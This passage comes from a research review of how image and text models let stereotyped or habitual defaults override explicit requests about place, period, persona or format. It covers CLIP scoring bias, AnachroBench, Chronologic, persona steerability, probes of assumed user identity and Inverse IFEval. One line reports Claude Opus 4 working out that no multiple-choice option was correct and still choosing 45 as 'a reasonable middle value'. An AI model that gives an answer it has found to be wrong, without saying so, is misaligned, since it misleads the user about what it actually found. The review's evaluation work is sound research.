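CLIP learned from captioned pictures on the web, as image generators do, and early versions of Stable Diffusion used CLIP's text encoder. If most pictures captioned "Egypt" show monuments, CLIP will associate the word with monuments. A pyramid outside the window could then raise an image's score for "an office in Cairo", and a developer who relied on that score would favor the stereotype.

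In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) tested automatic scorers on pairs of images, one correct but unusual and the other typical but wrong in one detail. One prompt asked for an animal beside a pond with a single small branch behind it. The correct image showed a cockroach and one branch, while the other showed a cat but got the branch wrong. A scorer passed if it gave the correct image the higher score.

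| Scorer | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 51% | 54% |
| CLIP score | 25% | 28% | 32% |

CLIP chose the typical but wrong image about seven times in ten. GPT-5's results are harder to interpret because the researchers counted a tie as a failure. If GPT-5 often gave both images the same score, it may have failed to notice the error without preferring the typical image. None of the examples tests a landmark or a date, but a pyramid seems like the kind of typical detail that could offset a mistake elsewhere in the image.

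The scorers that favoured traditional attire when a caption named a country may have had the same problem, and scoring instructions can add to it. Malakouti and colleagues asked GPT-4o how well an image depicted an activity "as it would typically appear in the specified country", and reserved a score of 5 for an image "exactly as expected". An image of an office in Cairo that could equally be in Athens might lose points under this rule, even though it meets the request.

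Scores based on one embedding for a whole image can also miss small cultural details, as *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) notes. This may help explain why CLIP scores hardly changed during repeated edits while human ratings fell sharply.

These preferences affect users when a system generates several images and returns the one with the best score. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) tested this with 300 CulturalFrames prompts, each with three or four images that people had already rated. Choosing at random gave an average fit of 0.730, and always choosing the best image would have given 0.929. CLIP's choices averaged 0.799, but the share of raters who flagged a stereotype was 2.6 percentage points higher than with random choice. A smaller version of CLIP did not increase that share.

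A small VLM judge, Qwen3-VL-4B, averaged only 0.770 and picked the first image 49% of the time, against 28% expected by chance. The 8B version had almost no bias toward the first image, averaged about 0.827 and caused no detectable increase in stereotypes. Better judges can therefore reduce the problem, at least when they choose between existing images.

### Spotting the wrong period

To judge a date, a person or scorer must recognise an object and also know when it existed. *AnachroBench* tests these two abilities separately. The researchers collected photographs taken between 1870 and 1929 in Germany, the United States, the Netherlands, France, Russia, Korea, China and Japan. A Gemini model added a modern object to each, such as a golf cart or a helicopter, and human checkers kept 1,600 convincing results.

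Eighteen vision-language models then answered two questions about each original and edited photograph: whether it contained the object, and whether the scene was consistent with the stated country and period. The table shows how often they marked an edited scene as inconsistent, counting only images in which they had detected the object. The human figure comes from a smaller sample.

| Judge | Edited scenes rejected after seeing the object |
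|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.1% |
| People | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% |
| CogVLM2-19B, the best open model | 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 22.8% |

Llama was usually the best at detecting the objects, yet it accepted most of the scenes that contained them. The commercial models accepted 84% to 100% of the scenes to which the researchers had added an object from the right period, so they weren't simply rejecting edited photographs. The Gemini judges might have had an advantage on images edited by Gemini, but they also came first on 432 images edited by an OpenAI model.

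In AnachroBench, the weaker judges were much better at answering questions about particular objects than at deciding whether a whole scene suited its century. This supports the method used for HistVis, in which judges answered questions about objects rather than the whole scene.

Giving the judge dates can help too. The researchers chose 84 pairs that most of the six models tested had failed, then told the models when the object was invented or became common. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 10.7% to 92.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 72.6% to 91.7%. Llama's stayed at 4.8%, so some models can't use this information.

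The added objects all came into use after 1930, and the photographs were older. A judge that detects a helicopter in a scene from 1900 might still miss a 1990s telephone in an office from 1975. The benchmark includes no African countries.

Subtler differences are harder to judge. In *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Ranjan, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 600 questions about pictures of Indian artefacts from prehistory to the present. GPT-5.2 did best, with 58.7% correct overall.

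| Task | GPT-5.2 | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Name materials not available at the time | 92.1% | 6.25% |
| Choose the right period from four | 65.0% | 25% |
| Find the object from a different period | 57.1% | 25% |
| Put four objects in chronological order | 37.2% | 4.2% |

The main results compare the models with chance, not with people, so it is unclear how hard the questions are. Models newer than GPT-5.2 may do better. The models often assumed that more weathered objects were older, which is the finding most relevant to image generators. A judge with a similar habit might treat sepia as evidence that a picture shows the 1930s and mark a stereotyped image as having the right date.

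### A test that crosses place, date and style

None of the image studies described so far varies place, date and style in one design. A test could do so by requesting an office in every prompt, with three options for each attribute.

| Attribute | Left open | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | No place | Cairo | Milan |
| Date | No date | 1935 | 2025 |
| Style | "Picture" | "Black-and-white photograph" | "Colour photograph" |

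Combining them gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 prompts. Each would produce 100 images from the same 100 sets of starting noise, with prompt rewriting switched off.

Neutral prompts, which leave an attribute open, reveal the default, as in IMPLICIT-Bench. Suppose the undated prompt "a colour photograph of an office in Cairo" produces flat-screen monitors in 90 of 100 images. A request for 2025 then agrees with the default, and a request for 1935 contradicts it. The pyramids need a separate set of three prompts because they can displace the requested subject: "a photograph taken in Cairo", "a photograph of a monument in Cairo" and "a photograph of an office in Cairo".

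Each part of the request needs its own score. A VLM judge can check whether the picture shows an office, and a simple program can measure colour. For the date, the judge should list the objects it sees and compare them with a table of when each came into use. People who know Cairo should judge the place by checking whether anything in the picture contradicts it, so that an ordinary office doesn't lose points for lacking a pyramid. People should also check a sample of the automatic scores.

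The following invented counts show how many of 100 images from each of two models meet each requirement in the prompt "a colour photograph of an office in Cairo in 1935".

| Request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| An office | 95 | 80 |
| Nothing contradicts Cairo | 94 | 80 |
| Nothing from after 1935 | 38 | 80 |
| A photograph in colour | 93 | 80 |
| Average | 80 | 80 |

Models A and B have the same average score, but Model A gets the date wrong in 62 of 100 images. At most 38 of its images can therefore meet the whole prompt, compared with as many as 80 of Model B's. A longer list of questions can hide the failure further. If only one of ten questions concerns the date, an image that gets the date wrong by showing a laptop on the desk can still score 0.9. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) found that scores based on questions often cluster near the maximum of 1.0, which makes it hard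 to separate good images from better ones.

Testing the attributes in combination helps to find the cause. The next table, also invented, shows how many of Model A's images contain nothing from after 1935 for each of the nine prompts that request that year.

| Place | Black-and-white photograph | Style left open | Colour photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cairo | 88 | 81 | 38 |
| Milan | 90 | 84 | 41 |
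| No place | 91 | 83 | 40 |

In every row, the images miss the requested date mainly when the prompt asks for colour. The likely cause is an association between colour photographs and recent scenes, not anything to do with Egypt. If this happened only in the Cairo row, the place would be the better explanation. Testing only the full Cairo prompt wouldn't show which explanation was right.

Model A's black-and-white images show that it can draw a 1930s office in Cairo, but the researchers would still need to check that it can do so in colour. They could describe the contents without giving the year, for example "a colour photograph of an office in Cairo with a typewriter, a rotary telephone and no computers". If 86 of 100 images succeed, the earlier failures are overrides. If hardly any do, the model may still lack the knowledge to draw the scene. The researchers would also need to test the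 judge on real photographs of known date and place, since a judge that fails on those can't be trusted with generated ones.

With 100 images per prompt, a result near 40% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the gap between 38% for Cairo and 41% for Milan is too small to distinguish from chance. Reliably detecting a difference between 40% and 50% would take about 390 images per prompt, or roughly 10,500 for all 27 prompts, compared with the 30,000 images in HistVis.

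## Text models asked to write from a given place or period

Users also ask language models for a story from Norway or a letter from 1875. A reader can check the place and date much as they would in a picture, and the voice of the prose corresponds to photographic style. A story also has a plot, which a single image lacks, so a story full of fjords can still have a plot with nothing Norwegian about it.

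### One plot for 236 countries

In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) collected 11,800 stories from gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with 50 for each of 236 countries. The prompts followed the pattern "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". The researchers included "potential" because without it the model had often summarised existing novels.

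The stories contain many national symbols. The Norwegian ones have fjords and heroines called Freya, and 20 of the 50 are titled "The Whispering Pines". Almost every Palestinian story has an olive tree, and 23 of the 50 American titles begin with "The Last Train". Some of the symbols are inaccurate. Freya is a very rare name in Norway today, and deep pine forests seldom grow beside fjords.

Most of the stories share one plot. The main character lives in or returns to a small town or village, finds that people have lost touch with their traditions, and revives the community by organising an event. In a Ghanaian story, smartphones and the city have distracted the young people, so the heroine holds a festival and teaches them the old dances. The Norwegian version often adds a forest spirit. In Norway's best-known folk tales, by contrast, the hero leaves home for good to seek his fortune.

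Rettberg and Wigers note that the plot resembles the films of Hallmark, an American television company, and suspect it came from American training data. That is plausible, but the resemblance alone can't establish it. Their evidence for the shared plot comes from reading the stories for four countries closely and sampling many others, not from counting. They found that the same content kept recurring after the first ten stories from a country. They also generated 50 stories with no nationality in the prompt but don't describe them in the paper, so it is unclear whether naming a country affects the plot at all.

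The plot and the symbols are defaults. "A Norwegian story" specifies no period, setting or events, and it could reasonably mean something traditional.

### Stories with the national words removed

*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a story depends on the nationality in the prompt. Five older models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, wrote stories on 125 topics for children of 193 nationalities. Each model wrote 120,625 stories, five per prompt.

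The researchers trained a classifier to guess the nationality from the story. On GPT-4o mini's stories it reached an F1 score of 0.968, compared with 0.005 for random guessing. They then ranked all the words by how strongly each was associated with a nationality. When they masked the top 11%, the classifier did no better than chance. For the other models, the figure ranged from 9% to 17%. Masking random words reduced the score much more slowly.

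These percentages may understate how common the national words are. Each nationality has its own list, and the percentage appears to be the list's share of the vocabulary of all the stories together. The stories for one nationality use only part of that vocabulary, so the list could make up a much larger share of the different words in them.

The researchers then compared the remaining text. With the sport masked, "loved to play baseball" and "loved to play cricket" become the same phrase, which appeared in stories for 58 nationalities. "There lived a young boy named", followed by a masked name, appeared for all 193. One of the researchers' measures divides the number of four-word sequences that two stories share by the number of distinct four-word sequences in the two stories combined. The table gives GPT-4o mini's averages for stories on the same topic.

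| Stories compared | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Different nationalities | 0.0161 | 0.0206 |
| Same nationality | 0.0217 | 0.0247 |

A score of 0.0206 means that two stories with 1,000 distinct sequences between them share about 21, which is little sign of a shared template. Some of the increase is automatic, because masking replaces different words with the same blank. Comparing the rows is more useful. After masking, stories for different nationalities were 83% as similar to each other as stories for the same nationality, up from 74% before masking. The nationality evidently had little effect on the remaining wording. This measure can't detect a shared plot told in different words, so it complements Rettberg and Wigers's reading but doesn't confirm it.

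Bhatt and colleagues also checked the national words against SeeGULL, the collection of stereotypes that Jha and colleagues used for images. At most 1.9% of a country's words matched a recorded stereotype. The stories can still contain stereotypes, because the matches are mostly traits such as "witty" or "religious", while many of the national words are names, sports and places. For example, one South Korean story has a school named after the hanbok, the traditional dress, a marker that a list of traits wouldn't include.

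GPT-4o mini's stories contained at least one stereotype match for 61 countries. For 19 of them, mostly in Africa and West Asia, the matching words were offensive on average, though these averages can depend on very few words. The method also ignores context, so "violent" counted as a stereotype of Syria even if it described a storm.

These prompts allow a familiar story with a few local names. Bhatt and colleagues accept that this is sometimes the right choice, for example when a teacher wants the same story to feel familiar to different children.

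### Indian readers and their own towns

In *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), 108 people from 71 places in India marked the mistakes in 540 stories set in places they knew. Six models wrote the stories in English and 13 Indian languages, and 88% of the stories contained at least one mistake. That figure includes spelling and grammar mistakes, which were the main problem in the Indian languages. In English, cultural inaccuracies were the most common type, at 0.8 per story.

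Some complaints about GPT-4's stories in an earlier round resembled those in the image studies. Pupils in Rajasthan wore festival clothes to school. In a story about Kathmandu, Nepal, people bartered apples for grain, and a reader asked, "Is this story set in the Middle Ages?" However, some prompts in the main study encouraged an emphasis on tradition, including one for a story about a tourist who learns unfamiliar customs from a local family.

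Bhagat and colleagues turned the mistakes into factual questions, which the models answered correctly 76.9% of the time in English and 59.8% in Indian languages. Because the models usually gave the right fact when asked directly, many of the mistakes probably didn't come from a lack of knowledge. Some may have, especially in the Indian languages.

### Imitating the prose of 1914

A requested date should change the prose as well as the facts. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. A separate model, trained to date prose, then estimated when each continuation was written.

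Its date estimates for GPT-4o's continuations peaked in the 21st century. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between these estimates and those for real passages, which would be zero if the two distributions matched, was 0.310 with one example of period prose in the prompt and 0.350 with 20. After a 1913 passage about photography, GPT-4o wrote about "wildlife and candid human photography".

Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) worked much better. The researchers trained GPT-4o mini on about 2,000 passages from the period, each paired with its real continuation, and the divergence fell to 0.002. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006, but its prose was less coherent.

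People were harder to fool in another test, where the models answered questions on subjects that were understood differently at the time, such as beri-beri, which many then blamed on a fungus. Expert readers saw three model answers beside the real passage and tried to pick the real one. They were right 56% of the time. They picked the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, GPT-4o's 10% and the ordinary GPT-4o mini's 4%.

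The continuation task explicitly asked for a period style, and GPT-4o usually failed it. The success of fine-tuning doesn't prove that the original model could have written such prose, because the training may have taught it something new. But up to 20% of the answers in the second test, depending on the model, contained a disclaimer, for example that something was not yet known in 1914. In those answers, the model identified a limit of the period's knowledge but described it from a later point of view.

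### A benchmark for 1831 to 1930

In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 866 questions drawn from 187 English-language texts, including diaries, textbooks, trial records and novels. They avoided famous works, which models might have memorised. Each question comes with a frame that gives a date and often a social position, because "Victorian" is too vague and people in 1876 disagreed as much as they do now. Depending on the question, models must give facts known at the time, supply a missing sentence, or write a new passage or a line of dialogue.

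Substance and style receive separate scores. For substance, a language model compares the answer with the text's own answer or, on harder questions, with several good and bad answers. For style, another model estimates the date of the prose. The style score is high when these estimates are distributed like those for real passages of similar length and date. An answer can therefore sound right for 1861 and still express a view its supposed author would not have held.

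One frame describes a U.S. Army engineer writing about coastal forts in 1861. The question is what use the new 15-inch smooth-bore guns are, and whether rifled guns will replace all smooth-bores. The model must write three sentences that could have appeared in the engineer's text. The researchers had six answers ready for comparison, and a judge model compared them in pairs. From the results they calculated a strength for each answer, such that:

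probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B))

| Answer | Strength |
|---|---|
| Real passage by the engineer | 4.33 |
| Second real passage by the engineer | 1.40 |
| Imitation by Claude Opus 5 | 1.34 |
| Imitation by Gemini 3.6 Flash | −1.61 |
| GPT-4o's answer, the one being tested | −1.65 |
| Real passage from 1873, with British terms | −2.33 |
| Real passage from 1864, about siege warfare | −3.12 |

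GPT-4o's answer gave each type of gun its own role "until rifled technology matures further". That phrase probably counted against it, because the judge's instructions penalised answers that showed too much knowledge of the future. The answer is 2.99 below Claude's imitation, so it would beat that imitation only about 5% of the time. Its final score was 0.159, on a scale where the average real answer gets 0.9. The two passages at the bottom are real 19th-century prose, but they lost because they came from the wrong writers and dates.

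### Commercial models and models trained on old text

The table gives the main results out of 100. "New passages" includes dialogue, and real answers would average about 90 in that column.

| Model | Missing text | New passages | Knowledge and inference | Date of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 |
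| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8 | 60.9 | 98.2 | 76.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 |
| Talkie-1930, chat version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 |

GPT-4o's low style score agrees with the 2025 experiment, but the newest models can write text that convincingly matches the requested period without fine-tuning. The earlier finding that prompts can't produce period style therefore no longer holds, at least for the features that the dating model detects. Writing a passage that suits a particular person at a particular time is still the hardest task. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra perform about equally well on it, because the gap between their scores is smaller than the roughly 11 points needed to be statistically reliable. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 improved its style but made it much worse at supplying missing text.

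The frames influence the answers. When Underwood and colleagues shuffled them so that each question came with the wrong date and social position, GPT-5.4's score for new passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3, and its scores for missing text and for knowledge fell by six or seven points.

Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text published before 1931, did badly when it had to write answers. But it led the open models on another test, which measures the probability a model assigns to each of several prepared answers. When filling in missing text, the version without chat training gave the real answer the highest probability 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for a model of the same size trained on web text. Talkie evidently reflects the period's wording better than its written answers suggest, and those answers may be poor partly because it has trouble following complicated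 instructions.

Training a model only on text from before a cutoff date keeps out later things such as smartphones, but it doesn't fix the model at one date or teach it to distinguish 1840 from 1910. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026), the historian Benjamin Breen asked 100 copies of Talkie, one such model, what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. He traces its conversational manner to the etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides used in its chat training, including one from 1859. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a similar model with an earlier cutoff.

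*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that surviving documents from a period over-represent literate and well-connected people, so a model trained on them can't show what "people in 1930" believed.

### When a model can recognise its own weak answer

Underwood and colleagues showed each model its own answers that had scored below 0.5, each beside the real answer. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, often recognised that the real answer was better, choosing it over their own 71% to 84% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

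This is evidence against a simple knowledge gap. A model with no knowledge of American coastal guns in 1861 would have little basis for preferring the engineer's view to its own. However, the model might have recognised machine-written prose without any knowledge of guns. The classifier that the researchers trained to detect such prose could usually tell even the newest models' answers from real passages. In an informal trial, Claude Opus 5 rejected a fake sentence from an 1871 fashion column because it described a sleeve without naming a fabric or a type of sleeve. That explanation draws on knowledge of the period, but it is one of a few chosen examples and may not reflect how the model made its choice.

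Recognising a good answer is also easier than writing one, for people as well as models, so the result doesn't meet this report's definition of an override. A better test would let the model criticise and rewrite its weak answers. If the rewrites scored well, the model had enough knowledge but didn't use it the first time.

Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, separated the two abilities more directly. They had models play historical characters such as Shakespeare and asked each character whether he or she knew what a smartphone was. In a separate run, they asked what the character usually did when its battery died, with "I cannot answer that question" among five options. In 65.0% of cases, GPT-4o answered in the first run that the character didn't know the modern thing but failed to choose that option in the second. This is the closest parallel in text to the smartphone in a picture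 of the 1950s, because the model's first answer showed that it could identify the object as out of place.

GPT-5.5 failed in the same way in only 4.5% of cases, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 6.8%. Newer models have largely solved this version of the problem, although the test is easier than an open conversation because the refusal is one of the options.

### The stock Victorian

The newest models still have faults like those in the image studies. Underwood and colleagues found that these models exaggerate whatever seems most old-fashioned, much as an image generator might put pyramids outside a Cairo office. Characters in 19th-century novels say "thee" and "thou" where they shouldn't, and women become excessively pious. The researchers noticed these faults while reading the answers and don't report how common they are.

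The comparison with image generators is limited because most of the prompts in these studies don't contradict a stereotype. A Norwegian story can include fjords, and an American fashion writer of the 1870s may well sound formal. If a model makes a novel's heroine pious when she wasn't, it has imitated the novel poorly, but it has replaced an explicit request only if the prompt described her differently. Tests that give a model a persona with unexpected views, which the next section covers, are closer to a request for "a colour photograph of the 1930s".

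A historical test could do the same with a *Chronologic* question about how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to the emergence of Western education in India. The model is asked to answer as an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922, who argued that Indians had established the Hindu College long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. One of the wrong answers comes from a colonial government report of 1882, which credits Macaulay. As in IMPLICIT-Bench, the question could be asked with no frame, with the 1882 frame, which agrees with the familiar account, and with the 1922 frame, which contradicts it. If a model given the 1922 frame wrote the nationalist's answer in some attempts but credited Macaulay in others, the familiar account would have overridden the request in those other attempts.

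## Text models given facts or instructions that go against their habits

Unlike a model that writes a stock village story for Norway, a language model contradicts its prompt if it argues for military cuts when asked for the views of a political liberal who wants higher military spending. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) tests requests like this one and calls a persona "incongruous" if one of its traits makes another less likely in survey data. Such people aren't rare. In one of the surveys analysed, 44.5% of Americans who identified as liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

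### Personas whose traits seldom go together

Liu and colleagues took 60 opinions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, 20 each on politics, race and gender. Seven models wrote short statements from the point of view of someone who held each opinion. Some prompts gave only the opinion. Others also gave the person's group, which was either the one that holds the opinion more often (a congruous persona) or the one that holds it less often (an incongruous persona). The groups were liberals and conservatives, Black and white people, and men and women.

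GPT-4 then classified each of the 105,000 statements as supporting either the requested opinion or the opposite one. Steerability is the percentage that supported the requested opinion. On a sample of 1,200 statements, GPT-4's labels agreed closely with people's (an F1 score of 96.3%). The table gives the average steerability of the seven models.

| Topic | Opinion only | Congruous persona | Incongruous persona |
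|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The gaps between the last two columns are 16.6, 7.9 and 4.7 percentage points, which average 9.7. The paper reports this average as its main result, that models are "9.7% less steerable" towards incongruous personas.

Compared with the "opinion only" prompts, which named no group, adding the group that usually holds an opinion made almost no difference, while adding the other group lowered the score. GPT-3.5 Turbo supported the requested political opinion in 100% of its statements with "opinion only" prompts, but in only 83.5% when the persona was incongruous. The model could clearly express those opinions, so the group's usual views seem to have overridden about one request in six. However, GPT-4 had to assign every statement to one side or the other, so some of the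 statements counted against the requested opinion may have been vague rather than opposed to it.

The political gap varied by model and did not always shrink with size. In Tülu 2, an open model trained on example answers, it was 26.2 points with 7 billion parameters and 10.7 with 70 billion. In Llama 2's chat models, it was about 15 points at both sizes. Models that had also learned from people's preferences between answers were more steerable overall, but their training data differed in other ways too.

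GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most steerable model and had almost no gap for race or gender, but its statements were the most alike. Their semantic diversity, the average distance between their embeddings, was 0.186, compared with 0.535 for the larger Tülu 2. Stronger guidance in image models similarly makes their images less varied.

A model's own answer to a survey question hardly predicted which opinions it could express for a persona. Models were easier to steer towards the side that matched their own answer only 51.5% of the time. The pull therefore seems to come mostly from the group named in the prompt rather than from the model's default opinion.

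### Users who state one group and like what another group likes

Users can also state facts about themselves. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated 14,000 conversations with three small open models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B). In 7,500 of them, the user first stated an age group, gender, race or income level, then asked for six rounds about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits associated with a different group. For example, a man might ask for advice about designing clothes.

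The researchers measured the models' assumptions about the user in four ways:

- A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal numbers, predicted the user's group.
- The model received the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is", and the researchers compared the surprisal of each possible ending. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability, so the likeliest ending has the lowest surprisal.
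- The user asked directly, "What is my gender?"
- The user made requests that depend on the answer, such as for a story about the user's favourite hobby.

The table shows how often the probe chose the stated group and the stereotyped one at the end of the conversation, for some of the 30 pairings.

| Stated group | Interests associated with | Gemma: stated | Gemma: stereotyped | Llama: stated | Llama: stereotyped |
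|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Men | 69.0% | 29.4% | 55.0% | 38.6% |
| Man | Women | 55.8% | 41.4% | 60.6% | 28.6% |
| Non-binary | Women | 37.1% | 59.8% | 89.3% | 1.0% |
| Black | Hispanic people | 23.9% | 74.2% | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Black | White people | 97.0% | 3.0% | 99.7% | 0.0% |
| White | Asian people | 32.0% | 68.0% | 43.1% | 54.2% |
| Older adult | Teenagers | 89.5% | 6.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
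| Low income | High earners | 90.3% | 9.7% | 94.0% | 0.0% |

Gemma and Llama kept the stated group most reliably for children, older adults and people with low incomes. Llama also kept the stated race of Black and Hispanic users in at least 96% of cases. Gemma kept the stated race reliably only when the interests were associated with white people. Both models were prone to losing the stated gender.

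In OLMo, by contrast, the stated gender faded but the stereotyped one did not replace it. For men with stereotypically female interests, the probe predicted "male" in 42.2% of cases, down from 81.2% after neutral conversations, and never predicted "female".

The probe results probably exaggerate the problem. When women with stereotypically male interests asked Llama directly about their gender, it named only the correct one in 97.6% of answers, although the probe chose "female" in 55.0% of cases. The model still had access to the stated fact. The researchers trained the probes only on introductions, and later in a conversation the probes may respond partly to the topic. After neutral conversations in which users revealed nothing about themselves, Gemma's age probe chose "child" every time.

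Surprisal measurements provide some independent support, at least for gender. For men with stereotypically female interests, "female" terms had the lowest surprisal in 69.2% of Llama's conversations, compared with 36.4% for neutral conversations.

The effect was smaller in the models' answers, which are all that users see. When asked directly, none of the three models often named the stereotyped group, though Gemma usually avoided naming any gender. When asked indirectly, Gemma named only the stereotyped gender in 7.8% of answers to women, 8.6% of answers to men and about a quarter of answers to non-binary users. Llama's highest rate was 11.4%, for white users with stereotypically Hispanic interests. A story that turns a man into a woman after he has stated his gender clearly overrides what he said, but the probes suggest a much higher rate of this than the stories do.

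### Steering back to the stated group

Neplenbroek and colleagues could correct many of these answers by changing the model's internal numbers while it wrote:

steered numbers = original numbers + *N* × probe weights for the stated group

The probe weights show which internal numbers distinguish that group from the others, and *N* sets the strength. The researchers used 1 for Llama, 2 for OLMo and 200 for Gemma, whose probe weights were about 100 times smaller than Llama's.

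For men with stereotypically female interests, steering raised the share of Gemma's indirect answers that named only the correct gender from 46.4% to 81.4%. The share after neutral conversations was 56.5%, so steering did more than cancel the stereotype. It also made the user's gender come up more often, which not every user would want. At much higher steering strengths, Gemma's story about a hobby broke down into repetition about a "son".

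According to the paper's text, after steering, the stated group had the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of conversations for every model. But the paper's table for Gemma includes three pairings between 68.8% and 72.0%, though these had also improved considerably.

The method requires knowing the right group, which is easy when the user has stated it. When users hadn't, the researchers steered towards "no information" instead, which often backfired. After conversations about stereotypically Hispanic interests, the share of Llama's indirect answers that named only Hispanic people rose from 34.3% to 42.0%. Attempts to steer Qwen-Image away from stereotypes were similarly limited, since they worked best with the correct contrast.

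### Eight kinds of counterintuitive instruction

Some habits come from how developers train chat models to give useful answers. The example answers used in training tend to be correct, well spelled and neatly formatted, so a user who wants something else is asking for what the training discouraged. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,012 prompts of eight kinds, half in English and half in Chinese. It is named after IFEval, an earlier test of ordinary instructions.

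Judge models scored the answers, and the researchers adjusted the judging until it matched human experts 98% of the time. The table gives English scores out of 100. The last two columns compare two versions of Qwen3-235B, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't.

| What the prompt requires | o3 | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3, reasoning | Qwen3, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that no multiple-choice option is right | 56.7 | 51.9 | 5.9 | 34.8 |
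| Include deliberate errors, such as a set number of typos | 88.4 | 45.0 | 56.6 | 35.7 |
| Write code without comments | 82.9 | 82.9 | 79.7 | 85.4 |
| Give advice without lists or paragraph breaks | 68.4 | 44.8 | 57.9 | 21.7 |
| Answer some easy questions wrongly on purpose | 78.9 | 30.8 | 58.4 | 21.9 |
| Answer a simple question that looks like a standard problem | 70.6 | 52.0 | 40.3 | 46.8 |
| Follow only the latest of several changing instructions | 84.6 | 56.2 | 64.8 | 59.3 |
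| Answer from a passage that contains a falsehood | 82.1 | 64.2 | 68.5 | 51.9 |
| Overall | 75.7 | 50.3 | 54.2 | 40.3 |

Habit overrides instructions most clearly when a model is asked to give wrong answers, because a model that knows the capital of Japan can easily name another city. When told to answer only one of five easy questions correctly, ByteDance's Doubao 1.6 answered all five correctly.

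The passages with falsehoods are the closest parallel to a fact stated in an image prompt. One attributes *The Hound of the Baskervilles* to H. G. Wells, and the model must answer from the passage without correcting it. Most models did fairly well on these passages. The category may also include other kinds of task, since one published failure comes from a prompt that asked for the letter "b" at the end of every word.

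Two of the eight kinds don't test whether a model follows an explicit instruction to break a habit. In one, a cup full of water weighs 150 grams, and it weighs 100 grams after someone pours out two-thirds of the water. The empty cup must weigh 75 grams, but the options are 25, 35, 45 and 55. Claude Opus 4 worked out the right answer, noticed that it wasn't an option, and chose 45 as "a reasonable middle value". The prompt had no instruction to point out mistakes, so choosing a wrong option shows a poor default rather than a habit overriding an instruction. The other kind is a trick question, such as how far two runners go on a 400-metre path when the prompt also gives their speeds.

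### Reasoning and model size

Reasoning raised Qwen3's overall score by 14 points in English and 27 in Chinese. The English gains were largest for deliberately wrong answers and unusual formatting, at about 36 points each. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets models reconsider what they learned in training.

But reasoning lowered the score for three of the eight kinds, including by 29 points for questions without a correct option. A model that reasons may justify one of the wrong options, as Claude did with the cup. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a similarly mixed effect on ordinary instructions.

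The two versions of Qwen3 also differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate reasoning. Zhang and colleagues ran one Doubao model with reasoning switched on and off, and it scored higher with reasoning on. Turning reasoning off may not remove it completely. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its open-ended answers with its reasoning mode disabled. Unlike the habit of drawing pyramids, this habit often improves the result. Strict instructions to give only the answer raised compliance across five models from near zero to about 40%, but lowered accuracy by about 15 points.

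Larger models in the same family tended to do better. Without reasoning, Qwen3's English score rose from 30.4 for the 30-billion-parameter version to 40.3 for the 235-billion one. But OpenAI's o3-mini scored 74.7, almost as much as o3. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) found a clearer exception with questions about policies with counterintuitive effects, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly 73.5% of the time and the larger Claude Opus 4.6 only 64.8%.

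### Newer models and repeated attempts

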